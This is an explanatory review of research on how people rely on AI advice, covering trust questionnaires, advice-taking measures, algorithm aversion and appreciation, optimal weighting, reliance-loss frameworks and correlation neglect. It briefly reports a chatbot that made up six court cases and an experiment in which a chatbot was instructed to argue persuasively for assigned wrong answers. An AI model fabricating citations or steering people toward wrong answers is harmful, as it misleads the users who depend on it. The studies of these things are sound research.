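# Human Reliance on AI Advice: What Trust, Algorithm Aversion, Algorithm Appreciation and Over-Reliance Measure

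## Five measurements of reliance on AI advice and how they differ

Human reliance on AI advice is the degree to which people act on what an AI system recommends. Researchers study it mostly through experiments in which they give someone a question and an AI's answer, then observe what the person does with that answer. This research began with automated decision aids, well before chatbots existed, and has grown as chatbots have spread. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count of more than 700 million people using OpenAI's ChatGPT every week, mostly for information or practical guidance.

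Researchers worry about two mistakes people make with AI advice, accepting it when it is wrong and rejecting it when it is right. As an example of the first, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a chatbot had made up. Public claims about either mistake tend to be about "trust", such as "people trust AI too much". That word covers at least five different measurements, and a person can score high on one and low on another.

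In a hypothetical example, an accountant named Ana has to judge whether an invoice is genuine or fraudulent. She thinks it is genuine, but changes her mind when an AI adviser marks it as fraudulent. Auditors later establish that it was genuine. A researcher observing Ana and her office could measure reliance on the AI's advice in five ways.

| Measurement | What the researcher records | Attitude or behaviour | Compared with |
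|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Ana gives the AI 5 out of 7 on a questionnaire | Attitude | Nothing |
| Advice-taking | Ana changes her answer from "genuine" to "fraudulent" | Behaviour | Nothing beyond her own first answer |
| Algorithm aversion | For the next invoice Ana may ask the AI or a senior colleague, and she picks the colleague | Behaviour | Another adviser |
| Algorithm appreciation | Half the office sees the advice under the label "AI", half sees the same advice under "senior colleague", and more people switch in the "AI" half | Behaviour | Another adviser, in name only |
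| Over-reliance | Ana's new answer is wrong | Behaviour | The truth |

Ana's one switch counts in three of these rows. By itself, it is advice-taking. Compared with the switches of people who saw the other label, it helps test for algorithm appreciation. Compared with the auditors' finding, it is over-reliance. So the first thing to check in a claim about trust in AI is what the researchers compared with what.

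### The five constructs

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an adviser will help when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. This definition goes back to a 2004 paper on automation by Lee and See. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (XAI is explainable AI), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) use it to argue that questionnaires are better suited to measuring trust than records of behaviour are, because nobody can observe an attitude directly. One common questionnaire has 12 items, which the researcher combines into a single score. Some researchers also measure bodily signals, which the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* classes separately from self-report and behaviour. Ana's rating of 5 out of 7 does not show how accurate the AI is, because she could give the same 5 to an AI that is right 95% of the time and to one that is right 55% of the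 time.

Reliance is the general term for acting on advice, whatever one feels about the adviser. When the answer is a number, researchers usually report the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first answer toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. It is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it. When there are only two options, as with Ana's invoice, researchers report the switch fraction, which is how often people who first disagreed with the advice change their answer to match it. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was good.

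Algorithm aversion means choosing or weighting a human over an algorithm that is at least as accurate. If the senior colleague spots more fraud than the AI does, Ana is sensible to ask the colleague, so her choice isn't algorithm aversion. Many writers drop the accuracy condition and use the term for any preference for the human. *Guided By AI* (2024), for instance, defines algorithm aversion as a tendency to discount an AI's suggestions more heavily than a person's.

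People's recorded choice of adviser also depends on what the adviser will be allowed to do. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) showed 121 people three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday moral dilemmas and asked which adviser they would rather consult. It then described new tasks and asked which of the advisers, if any, people would consult, allow to draft a message, or allow to act for them. The share of choices for "none" rose from 12% for consulting to 38% for acting. The study measured only preference. It didn't test algorithm aversion, because all three advisers were AIs, or over-reliance, because the dilemmas had no correct answers.

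Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight under an algorithm's name than under a person's. The advice has to stay word for word the same, and one person making one decision can't reveal it; the researcher needs two groups, or many decisions by the same person. An experiment by Jones and colleagues shows what falls outside the definition. They had people discuss questions with either a chatbot or another participant, and introduced both simply as "an advisor". The chatbots brought people round to their answer, or kept them there, 83% of the time, against 65% for the humans. That looks like algorithm appreciation, but the chatbot's messages were about four times as long as the human ones and made far more use of mathematics, so the advice differed while the label stayed put. (The disguise was thin: 94% of those who talked to the chatbot guessed that it was an AI.)

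The use of this term also varies. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, describe algorithmic appreciation as uncritical over-reliance. Under the stricter definition, it need not be a mistake, since the algorithm may deserve the extra weight people give it.

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Ibrahim and colleagues define over-reliance more broadly to include handing a task to an AI when one shouldn't have, and they stress that it is a behavior, usually unintentional. Identifying wrongly accepted or rejected advice requires knowing the correct answer. For an invoice, the answer is known once the auditors have finished. For advice about a career or a marriage, it may never be known, and then a researcher can measure trust, advice-taking and preference but can't count errors.

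### The judge–advisor design

Most experiments on advice follow one procedure, the judge–advisor design, in which a person (the "judge") answers, sees advice, and answers again. A trial in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) ran like this:

1. The participant read a profile of some individual.
2. The participant made a two-way prediction about that individual and rated their own confidence from 1 to 7.
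3. The AI's prediction appeared with an explanation in plain language. The participant had to pick out the features that the AI had highlighted, so that the experimenters could check that people were reading.
4. The participant predicted again and rated their confidence again.

The measurement is the difference between steps 2 and 4. The confidence ratings matter because someone can keep an answer but feel much less sure of it.

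On a two-option question, participants can switch to the AI's answer only if their first answer disagreed with it. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) therefore showed the AI's advice only when it contradicted the participant's first answer. In an earlier trial that showed advice on every question, none of the ten students changed an answer after the AI agreed with them. Leaving out agreement saves time, but participants learn that advice always means the AI disagrees with them, and the researcher can no longer measure whether agreement makes people more confident. Jones and colleagues kept the agreement trials, and their chatbot agreed with the participant in two of the first four conversations.

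Their version adapts the design to a chatbot. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, rating their confidence in each answer on a slider. They then discussed five of the questions with the chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The chatbot (GPT-4.5 in the first experiment) had instructions to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong. In the first four conversations, it was right every time for one group, half the time for another, and never for a third. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, which was the test, the chatbot always disagreed with the participant.

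In the other main variant, the much rarer concurrent protocol, people see the AI's advice from the start. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. Twenty asked for an answer before showing the advice and 4 showed the advice straight away, with some papers in both groups. The concurrent protocol is probably closer to how people use chatbots, since they mostly ask them questions they can't answer themselves. But it doesn't record a first answer, so if Ana had seen "fraudulent" next to the invoice from the start and agreed, researchers couldn't tell whether the AI had influenced her or she would have said so anyway. They can only report how often people end up agreeing with the AI.

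Both versions give people the advice without their asking for it. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies from 2006 to 2020, about four fifths of which included laboratory experiments. The typical participant it describes has no say in whether advice arrives, decides within minutes, and never meets the anonymous adviser again. At work, Ana can choose not to open the AI, so an experiment that shows her the advice automatically may find that she takes a healthy amount of it even if she would never have asked for any.

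Records of real conversations avoid that problem, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they show what users type next and reveal little about what users privately believe or later decide.

### Where the measurements came from

The distinction between trust and reliance comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Lee and See treated trust as an attitude that influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. Earlier, in 1997, Parasuraman and Riley had called relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse." The concepts of over-reliance and under-reliance descend from these terms.

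The judge–advisor design and the weight of advice both come from the psychology of judgement and advice. Sniezek and Buckley introduced the design in 1995, and Scharowski and colleagues trace the weight of advice to a 1997 paper by Harvey and Fischer. The adviser was nearly always another person, and studies usually tested whether people made good use of a second opinion. Kämmer and colleagues note that researchers often compare the final estimate with the plain average of the two opinions. Algorithm aversion (Dietvorst and colleagues, 2015) and algorithm appreciation (Logg and colleagues, 2019) came from studies that replaced the human adviser with a machine. Logg and colleagues published in *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes*, the journal that contributed the most articles to the review by Kämmer and colleagues, although some reviewers classify both concepts under human–computer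 interaction.

Human–computer interaction, the branch of computer science that studies how people use computers, adopted both sets of methods and added a record of whether the advice was right in each case. Its researchers wanted to know whether a feature of a system, such as an explanation of its output, helped people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Most of the papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed date from 2023 to 2025, so over-reliance in this strict sense is a recent measurement.

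The borrowing left researchers using the same word for different measures. Scharowski and colleagues compared two 2019 experiments on trust. Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people followed the machine's prediction. Cheng and colleagues asked people to study an algorithm for university admissions, and measured trust with a survey scale. Lai and Tan reported that explanations raised trust, while Cheng and colleagues reported that they did not. These results may not conflict, because Lai and Tan measured behaviour and Cheng and colleagues measured an attitude.

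### Whether any of the five shows warranted confidence

Confidence in an AI is warranted when it matches the AI's capacity, meaning how often and by what margin the AI is right on a given kind of task, and when it rests on evidence of that capacity. None of the five measurements shows this on its own, not even over-reliance, the only one that depends on whether the AI's advice is correct. An accountant who rejects all of the AI's advice never over-relies on it, but she may know nothing about how good it is. Judging her confidence would also require knowing how much reliance the AI's accuracy justified.

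The measurements often don't rise and fall together, even when a single experiment includes both a rating and a record of behaviour.

Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, had 529 people play a game about splitting restaurant bills, in which they ordered either a hotdog or a lobster each round. An AI adviser called the Dining Guru recommended whichever dish would earn more points over time. Players had to move the mouse over the Dining Guru to see its recommendation, so the researchers knew who had looked. Players who said beforehand that they knew this type of game well reported more trust in the Dining Guru but followed it less, which is possible because a player can trust the adviser and still trust their own judgment more. A researcher using only a trust questionnaire would have expected these players to be the most likely to rely on the AI.

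The reverse happened in Jones and colleagues' first experiment, in the group whose chatbot had been wrong four times out of four. These people afterwards rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had adopted its answer in the fifth conversation. Some of that is chance, since people had been very unsure about the fifth question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% of participants across the experiment would have switched without any persuasion. The rest is reliance on an adviser with a terrible record, but not all of it is over-reliance, because the chatbot was designed to argue for the right answer in about half of the fifth conversations.

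People can have reasons to rely on advisers they doubt. Pal and colleagues interviewed eight graduate students who thought teaching assistants were more reliable than AI but still used AI because it was available at two in the morning and they could ask it questions without looking stupid. One said, "I use it way more than I probably should". Eight interviews can't show how common this is, and the students' descriptions of their own habits are weaker evidence than observing them would be.

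*Adjust for Trust* (2025) takes the two measurements in a more useful order. Participants rate their trust after each problem, and the researchers then check whether they switch to the AI's answer on the next one. The results still depend heavily on the choice of questions. When Jones and colleagues repeated their experiment and ended on a question that each participant had answered correctly and with high confidence, a chatbot that had again been wrong four times out of four persuaded 21% of people instead of 61%.

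## Working out how much reliance an AI's accuracy warrants

Switch rates such as 61% and 21% show how much people relied on a chatbot, but not how much they should have. A trust rating of 5 out of 7, or moving 40% of the way toward an AI's estimate, has the same limitation. To call any of these too much or too little, a researcher needs a benchmark, which depends on how accurate the AI is on the cases at hand, how accurate the person is without it, and how much their mistakes overlap. Researchers can measure all three with the judge–advisor design if the right answers are known.

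A published accuracy figure is often the wrong one to use. An AI that classifies 95% of invoices correctly in its developer's tests may do far worse on the handwritten ones that reach Ana's desk, and only her invoices matter for how much she should rely on it. (Chatbots are harder still, since they have no single accuracy figure.)

### The best weight for a numeric estimate

Suppose Ana and an AI each estimate what a repair should have cost, in thousands of dollars. Over many repairs, Ana's root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) is 10 and the AI's is 6. Neither is biased, so each one's overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the long run.

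If Ana moves a share w of the way from her estimate to the AI's, her final estimate is a mixture, with weight 1 − w on her own and w on the AI's. Its error is the same mixture of the two errors, so the average squared error is

(1 − w)²·Sh² + w²·Sa² + 2w(1 − w)·r·Sh·Sa

where Sh is Ana's typical error, Sa is the AI's, and r is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if her misses reveal nothing about the AI's and 1 if the two always rise and fall together. As w goes from 0 upward, the squared error first falls and then rises. It is lowest where its slope is zero:

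−2(1 − w)·Sh² + 2w·Sa² + 2(1 − 2w)·r·Sh·Sa = 0

Solving for w gives the best weight on the AI:

**w = (Sh² − r·Sh·Sa) / (Sh² + Sa² − 2r·Sh·Sa)**

With Sh = 10, Sa = 6 and no correlation, the weight on the AI's advice is 100/136, or 0.74, so Ana should move about three quarters of the way to the AI's estimate. The next table gives the result for three correlations, with the AI's typical error at 6.0 throughout.

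| Correlation of errors (r) | Best weight on the AI | Typical error at the best weight | Typical error if Ana moves 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 7.7 |

When r is 0, moving 40% of the way toward the AI's advice cuts Ana's typical error from 10 to 6.5, but she would have done better by copying the AI. Putting any weight between 0.47 and 1 on the advice would have beaten the AI alone.

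With r at 0.6, her own estimate adds no useful information and she should adopt the AI's. Above 0.6, the best weight on the AI's estimate is greater than 1, so she should go past it, away from her own. If both tend to miss in the same direction and she misses by more, the truth probably lies on the far side of the AI's estimate.

How far Ana should move toward the AI's answer also depends on her own accuracy. A colleague whose typical error is 5 should move only 41% of the way toward the same AI (with r at 0), so the 40% that is too little for Ana is about right for him. If a study reports only an average movement of 40%, readers can't distinguish these two cases. The plain average of the two opinions, a common benchmark in older advice research, is the best answer only when both sources are equally accurate.

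When r is 0, the formula is the standard rule for combining independent estimates, which weights each by its precision, or one divided by its squared error. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models people as following this rule, but using the precision they *believe* each source has. In this model, Ana would choose her 40% if she were right about the AI's accuracy but thought her own typical error was 4.9 instead of 10. A questionnaire about trust in AI would not detect this mistake, because it concerns her own accuracy.

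People do seem to make this mistake. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that participants responded too little to the AI's predictions, more because they were overconfident in their own judgement than because they doubted the AI.

### Relying the wrong amount and relying on the wrong cases

When there are only two options, Ana can either keep her answer or switch to the AI's, so she can't move 74% of the way. The overlap between her mistakes and the AI's then matters in a different way. Suppose she is right on 70 of 100 invoices and the AI is right on 80. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on about 38 invoices, and the AI is right on about 24 of those. Ana would get 80 right by always switching, but about 94 if she could tell which disagreements to switch on. If instead the AI's 20 mistakes all fall among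 Ana's 30, they disagree on only 10 invoices and the AI is right on all of them, so 80 is the most she can get.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, developed a way to measure how much of that potential people achieve. They treat the person's first answer and the AI's answer as two recommendations, and the person as someone choosing between them. Their measure of reliance is the switch fraction. They then compute four scores:

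1. The *baseline* is the score from always following whichever source is better on average.
2. The *benchmark* is the score of an ideal chooser, who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right on a case like this, and picks the likelier one.
3. The *restricted benchmark* is the score of an ideal chooser who has to switch exactly as often as the real person did, and who therefore switches where the AI's advantage is largest.
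4. The last score is what the real person achieved.

The *reliance loss* is the benchmark minus the restricted benchmark, or the score lost by switching too often or too seldom. The *discrimination loss* is the restricted benchmark minus the real score, or the score lost by switching on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the benchmark minus the baseline, which is the most anyone could gain by combining the two sources.

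Suppose Ana and the AI disagree on 100 invoices. The AI is right on 80% of the 60 typed invoices and 30% of the 40 handwritten ones. Ana switches to the AI's answer on 30 typed and 10 handwritten invoices. Her colleague Ben gave the same first answers but switches on 40 typed and 20 handwritten ones.

| Who decides | Switches to the AI | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever switches | 0 | 40 |
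| Everybody always switches (baseline) | 100 | 60 |
| Ideal chooser (benchmark) | 60 | 76 |
| Ideal chooser held to 40 switches | 40 | 64 |
| Ana | 40 | 54 |
| Ben | 60 | 56 |

Ana loses 12 answers by switching too rarely and 10 by switching on the wrong invoices. Ben switches as often as the ideal chooser, so his reliance loss is zero, but he loses 20 answers to poor discrimination, only two fewer than Ana loses in total. He needs to know about the handwriting, and telling him to raise or lower his trust in the AI would not help.

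The ideal chooser in this example still accepts 12 wrong answers from the AI and rejects 12 right ones, because even on typed invoices the AI is sometimes wrong. Anyone who counts each accepted wrong answer as over-reliance will therefore find it in someone who chose ideally. This is Guo and colleagues' main objection to the usual definition of appropriate reliance. They use "over-reliance" only for switching more often than the ideal chooser would, not for the number of wrong answers a person accepts.

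They applied the framework to three older experiments, and it changed the interpretation of two. Lai and Tan's 2019 study of fake hotel reviews was poorly suited to finding successful teamwork, because the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal chooser would gain very little from their answers. The framework also helped explain why people did better when they saw the AI's accuracy than when they saw a heatmap explaining its prediction. Reliance loss was similar in both groups, but people who knew the accuracy were better at choosing when to switch.

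In a 2021 experiment, Bansal and colleagues gave participants questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers didn't improve people's results, and the researchers suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did switch to the AI's answer more often than they should have, but that this barely affected their results. Nearly all the loss in performance came from switching on the wrong questions.

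The framework's weak point is how much the ideal chooser is assumed to know. In most experiments each case is unique, so nobody can observe how often the AI is right on similar cases. Guo and colleagues' main analysis treats the collected data as if they covered every possible case. This in effect gives the ideal chooser the answers, which exaggerates what a real person could have achieved. They also ran a more cautious version that groups similar cases, and report that it supports the same conclusions. The ideal chooser is also limited to the person's answer and the AI's. An LSAT question has four options, and reading the AI's explanation could lead someone to one that neither had picked.

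### Confidence that matches by luck

Knowing how much reliance is warranted doesn't settle whether a person has good reasons for relying that much. Say the AI is right on 70% of invoices, and both Ana and Ben are 70% confident in it. Ana picked up the number from office gossip. Ben checked 50 of the AI's past answers against the auditors' findings and counted 35 right ones. Today nothing in their behaviour distinguishes them. If an update cuts the AI's accuracy to 55%, though, and Ben keeps checking, his confidence will fall, while Ana's will stay where it is until the gossip changes. (Ben's evidence isn't that strong either. A score of 35 out of 50 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 56% to 81%.)

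*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) builds an account of trust around this difference. In this account, a person trusts an AI if she accepts being vulnerable to its mistakes and believes it will keep to a "contract", a specific thing people expect of it, such as classifying invoices correctly. The AI is trustworthy if it can keep to that contract. Her trust is *warranted* if the AI's trustworthiness causes it, either because she can observe the AI's reasoning or because, like Ben, she has seen how it behaves from the outside.

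Under the causal definition, researchers can test whether trust is warranted by giving one group a more accurate AI than another and checking whether trust differs between the groups. If it doesn't, something other than accuracy is producing the trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) uses the same idea to distinguish warranted trust from appropriate trust, which people often confuse. Warranted trust is usually appropriate, meaning at the right level, but trust can be appropriate without being warranted, as Ana's is.

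Jacovi and colleagues also question what it means to trust that an AI is correct. They imagine a model that is right only half the time on a two-option task. An explanation then shows that it is right more often for some groups of people than for others. Its overall accuracy hasn't changed, but a user can now trust it for the groups where it does better. So they take trust in correctness to mean that the user can see the patterns that separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Ben couldn't see those patterns when he switched on handwritten invoices.

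Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, object that trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, and that a causal link between them doesn't justify any particular level of trust. If an AI's accuracy drops from 95% to 55% and a user's confidence drops from 99% to 90% as a result, her trust passes the causal test but is still far too high.

An AI's accuracy can also cause trust without giving people a reason for it. For example, a company might spend more on advertising its more accurate product, and Ana might trust the product because she believes the adverts. Jacovi and colleagues say that the cause mustn't be accidental, but that word alone isn't enough to determine which causes count. Researchers can check directly whether people's confidence matches an AI's accuracy by varying that accuracy in an experiment. To check that the confidence rests on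 evidence, they also have to record what participants saw of the AI's performance.

Ferrario and Loi want trust to rest on a justified belief that the AI is trustworthy. They suggest that a doctor could form this belief by comparing the AI's diagnoses with those she would have made. This is a natural check, and the only one most people have, but the doctor may agree with the AI because both have learned to make the same mistake.

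### Correlation neglect

When two sources share information, people who treat them as independent count the shared part twice, which economists call correlation neglect. If Ana and the AI both flag an invoice because the supplier's address looks wrong, she may count that one clue as two.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) separates two harms from overlap. The AI has less new information to offer, and a person who doesn't notice the overlap also combines the information badly. The repair estimates show both. When the correlation between Ana's errors and the AI's rises from 0 to 0.6, the lowest error she can reach goes from 5.1 to 6.0. If she doesn't notice the correlation and still moves 74% of the way to the AI's estimate, her error is 6.4.

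*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) works out when this makes advice harmful in two-option decisions. In its model, a person and an AI each have a set of clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person may be fully, partly or not at all aware of the overlap. She multiplies the AI's evidence by a number, giving it full weight at 1 and discounting it below 1. The researchers call this number trust, but it is trust in name only because they estimate it from behaviour.

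Someone unaware that her evidence overlaps with the AI's adds the AI's evidence, weighted by her trust, to her own. If she gives it full weight and the overlap exceeds one half, the AI's advice can make her less accurate than she was alone, depending on how good the AI is. At an overlap of 0.9, it does so if the AI's evidence carries less than 80% as much information as hers. If she gives the AI half weight, harm becomes possible only above an overlap of 0.75. Distrust can therefore protect a person who double-counts shared evidence, so full trust isn't always the right target. But distrust also makes her fall behind the AI alone sooner as AIs improve.

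This is less alarming than it sounds. In the model, a person who ignores the overlap does worse than she would alone only if the AI is weaker than she is. Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), a press report on the study, says the team can do worse than either member separately, but that can't happen in the model. The harm is also small. If a person is right 76% of the time alone and gives the AI full weight, the equations imply that the worst possible AI lowers her accuracy to just under 75%. If the AI is better than she is, correlation neglect only keeps her from gaining as much from it as she could.

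Kong and colleagues then fitted the model to 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 online workers in ChatBench, a 2025 data set. The workers answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot. They gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the weight an ideal reasoner would have given it. Yet when the chatbot was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, they took its answer in 70% of disagreements. Both can be true because the weight applies to the strength of the evidence. If an AI gets a question right 98% of the time and a worker is 60% sure of a different answer, giving the AI's evidence 28% of its proper weight is still enough to change her mind.

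The data provide much less evidence about correlation neglect. The estimated overlap was about 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model from Meta. It was highest in maths, at about 0.20, and roughly zero in moral reasoning. Because the overlap was so small, the researchers could rule out only that workers ignored it completely. A task in which people and AIs learn from the same textbooks would be a better test.

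Better evidence comes from a 2023 radiology experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues. According to the summary in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and ignored how far those predictions relied on the same information as their own. These two errors can partly offset each other, which is one reason correcting only the first may help less than expected.

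### When a person and an AI together beat the better of the two

The claim that AI helps people decide can mean that people do better with the AI than without it, or that people and the AI together do better than either would alone. The second is much harder to achieve, and it is the result that justifies keeping both people and the AI involved.

The broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came where the AI alone was better than the person. According to MIT Sloan, where some of the researchers work, combinations often fell short on decisions and showed more promise on creative tasks. Clark's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (2024) gives the example of an AI that was right 73% of the time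 on its own at spotting fake reviews. Giving people the final say lowered the accuracy.

The same condition explains part of the gap between decisions and creative work. In a decision, a person who knows less than the AI has no good way to tell when to overrule it. In creative work, the person and the AI can do different parts of the job. According to the meta-analysis, as quoted in PYMNTS's *AI and Humans*, writing a document often takes knowledge that only the person has, along with routine text that the AI can fill in.

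In ChatBench, workers were right 61% of the time alone and 82% of the time with a chatbot. But workers using GPT-4o got 85%, while GPT-4o alone got 88%. Workers using Llama got 79.5% and Llama alone got 78.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Kong and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a statistical rule picked the answer more likely to be right whenever worker and AI disagreed. For GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. No participant's trust was adjusted, although Infobae reported the gain as the result of a test that did this. For Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers. The rule used only the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on the question, whereas the workers could read what the AI had written and judge whether it made sense. Reading the weaker AI's reasoning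 apparently helped them more than giving its answers a better-calibrated weight would have.

Kong and colleagues suggest withholding an AI's advice when the AI is too weak, showing the advice when the AI is moderately strong, and letting the AI decide alone when it is strong enough. They caution that their estimates come from paid online workers answering test questions and may not carry over to medicine or hiring.

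Deciding case by case whether to rely on an AI may work better than deciding once for the whole system. Moehring told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy in 2025 that the AI in the radiology experiment was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet didn't improve their accuracy on average. Seeing its predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident, especially that a patient was healthy, but less accurate when it was uncertain.

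In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the rest, along with the AI's predictions. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing up the cases, not from showing people the predictions. How well this division works depends on the quality of the AI's confidence scores. An AI that was confidently wrong on handwritten invoices would decide cases that Ana should have handled.

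## Asking people how much they trust an AI

Trust concerns what people expect of an AI, while a benchmark for reliance describes what they should do with its advice. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use a questionnaire. The answers are easy to collect but hard to interpret, partly because researchers don't agree on what trust is.

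### Two definitions and an objection

Most studies start from one of two definitions. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who wrote in 1995 about trust between people in organisations, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable. You trust someone if you accept that their actions could hurt you, because you expect them to do something that matters to you, even if you can't watch or control them. Lee and See also included vulnerability, but defined trust as an attitude of expecting help. Scharowski and colleagues call Lee and See's definition the most widespread in research on AI.

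A person can have the attitude that Lee and See describe without being willing to be vulnerable. Suppose Ana expects the AI to classify her invoices correctly, but checks every one because she would have to pay for any mistake. She would answer yes to "Do you expect the AI to get this right?" and no to "Would you let the AI approve this without checking?", though both are reasonable questions about trust.

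Mayer and colleagues also listed the qualities that make someone worth trusting: ability, benevolence and integrity. Lee and See adapted the list to machines as performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why people built it). Some researchers use questionnaires that cover only these reasons for trust, then report the result as trust itself.

Benevolence and integrity are hard to attribute to software, and some philosophers conclude that people can rely on a machine but can't trust it. The distinction goes back to Annette Baier, who argued in 1986 that people can be betrayed by someone they trust, but only disappointed by something they merely rely on. Her example was Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. By the same reasoning, an AI that misreads an invoice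 disappoints Ana, as a faulty scale would, but doesn't betray her.

Researchers who follow Lee and See can accept all this, because their definition needs only an expectation of help and no moral relationship. But the objection complicates measurement. Ana could feel betrayed by the company behind the AI if it had hidden a known flaw, so when she answers "How much do you trust this AI?" she may be rating the software's accuracy or the company's honesty, and researchers can't tell which from her number.

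In a review, Raees and Papangelis divide measurements of trust into *perceived* trust, which people report, *demonstrated* trust, which they show by acting on the system's output, and *actual* trust, which is meant to combine the two and capture why and how people trust. Demonstrated trust is the same as reliance. There is no settled way to measure actual trust, and Raees and Papangelis doubt that it can be measured accurately. They also use "actual trust" to mean the system's trustworthiness, which is confusing because trustworthiness is a property of the AI, not of the person who trusts it. If the AI gets 80% of Ana's invoices right, that accuracy is part of its trustworthiness, while her belief that it is competent is her perception of its trustworthiness.

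### The twelve-item checklist

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000, for automation in general. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Researchers who study AI usually swap "the system" for "the AI" and leave the rest alone. Nine of the statements fall into four groups by content:

| What the statement concerns | Examples |
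|---|---|
| Competence | "The system is dependable"; "The system is reliable" |
| Intentions | "The system is deceptive"; "The system behaves in an underhanded manner"; "The system has integrity" |
| Familiarity | "I am familiar with the system" |
| General reaction | "I am confident in the system"; "I am wary of the system"; "I can trust the system" |

The other three are harder to place. One combines suspicion of the system's intent, actions and outputs, so a person who doubts the outputs but has no view about intent has to guess how to answer.

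Only two of the 12 statements are plainly about how well the system works. The familiarity statement is the oddest, because agreeing with it counts toward trust. Ana might become familiar with an AI over a year by correcting its mistakes. If her rating of this statement rises from 1 to 7 in that time and her other answers stay the same, her average over the seven positive statements rises by almost 0.9 points.

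Researchers also disagree about how to score the answers. Jian and colleagues found that ratings of trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites (a correlation of about −0.95), and concluded that both lie on one scale. Some researchers therefore reverse the five negative statements and average all 12. Others calculate separate scores for trust and distrust.

Someone who knows nothing about an AI can get a similar average trust score to someone who knows it well. A newcomer with no opinion of the AI might answer "not at all" to every statement. After the negative statements are reverse-scored, her average is 3.5, close to the middle of the scale. Ben has seen the AI do well on typed invoices and badly on handwritten ones, so he both trusts and distrusts it, and gives every statement a 5. His average is 4.2.

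Scharowski and colleagues tested the checklist on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched two of four short videos and filled in the checklist after each one. In one video, a chatbot answered trivial questions correctly, for instance that a mouse is smaller than an elephant. In another, it gave absurd answers, such as that the sky is brown. The other two showed a self-driving car, which drove without failure in one and seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian in the other. Everyone saw one chatbot video and one car video, one with a good performance and one with a bad one.

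A statistical model that treated trust and distrust as a single attitude fitted the answers poorly. A model that treated them as two separate attitudes fitted better, though not on every criterion the researchers had set, and the correlation between the two was −0.70. The researchers recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust and never combining them.

The apparent split between trust and distrust may come from the wording of the questionnaire. The distrust statements are all worded negatively, and people sometimes misread or skip over negative statements, which can make those statements cluster together even if trust and distrust aren't separate attitudes. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this and note that it has happened with usability questionnaires. To support treating the two as separate, they cite theories of trust and participants' ratings of their own mood. Positive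 feelings correlated much more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17), while negative feelings correlated more strongly with distrust. But people who tend to give high numbers to everything would produce the same pattern, so the question remains open. Reporting two scores is still safer, because readers can combine them later but can't recover them from a single combined score.

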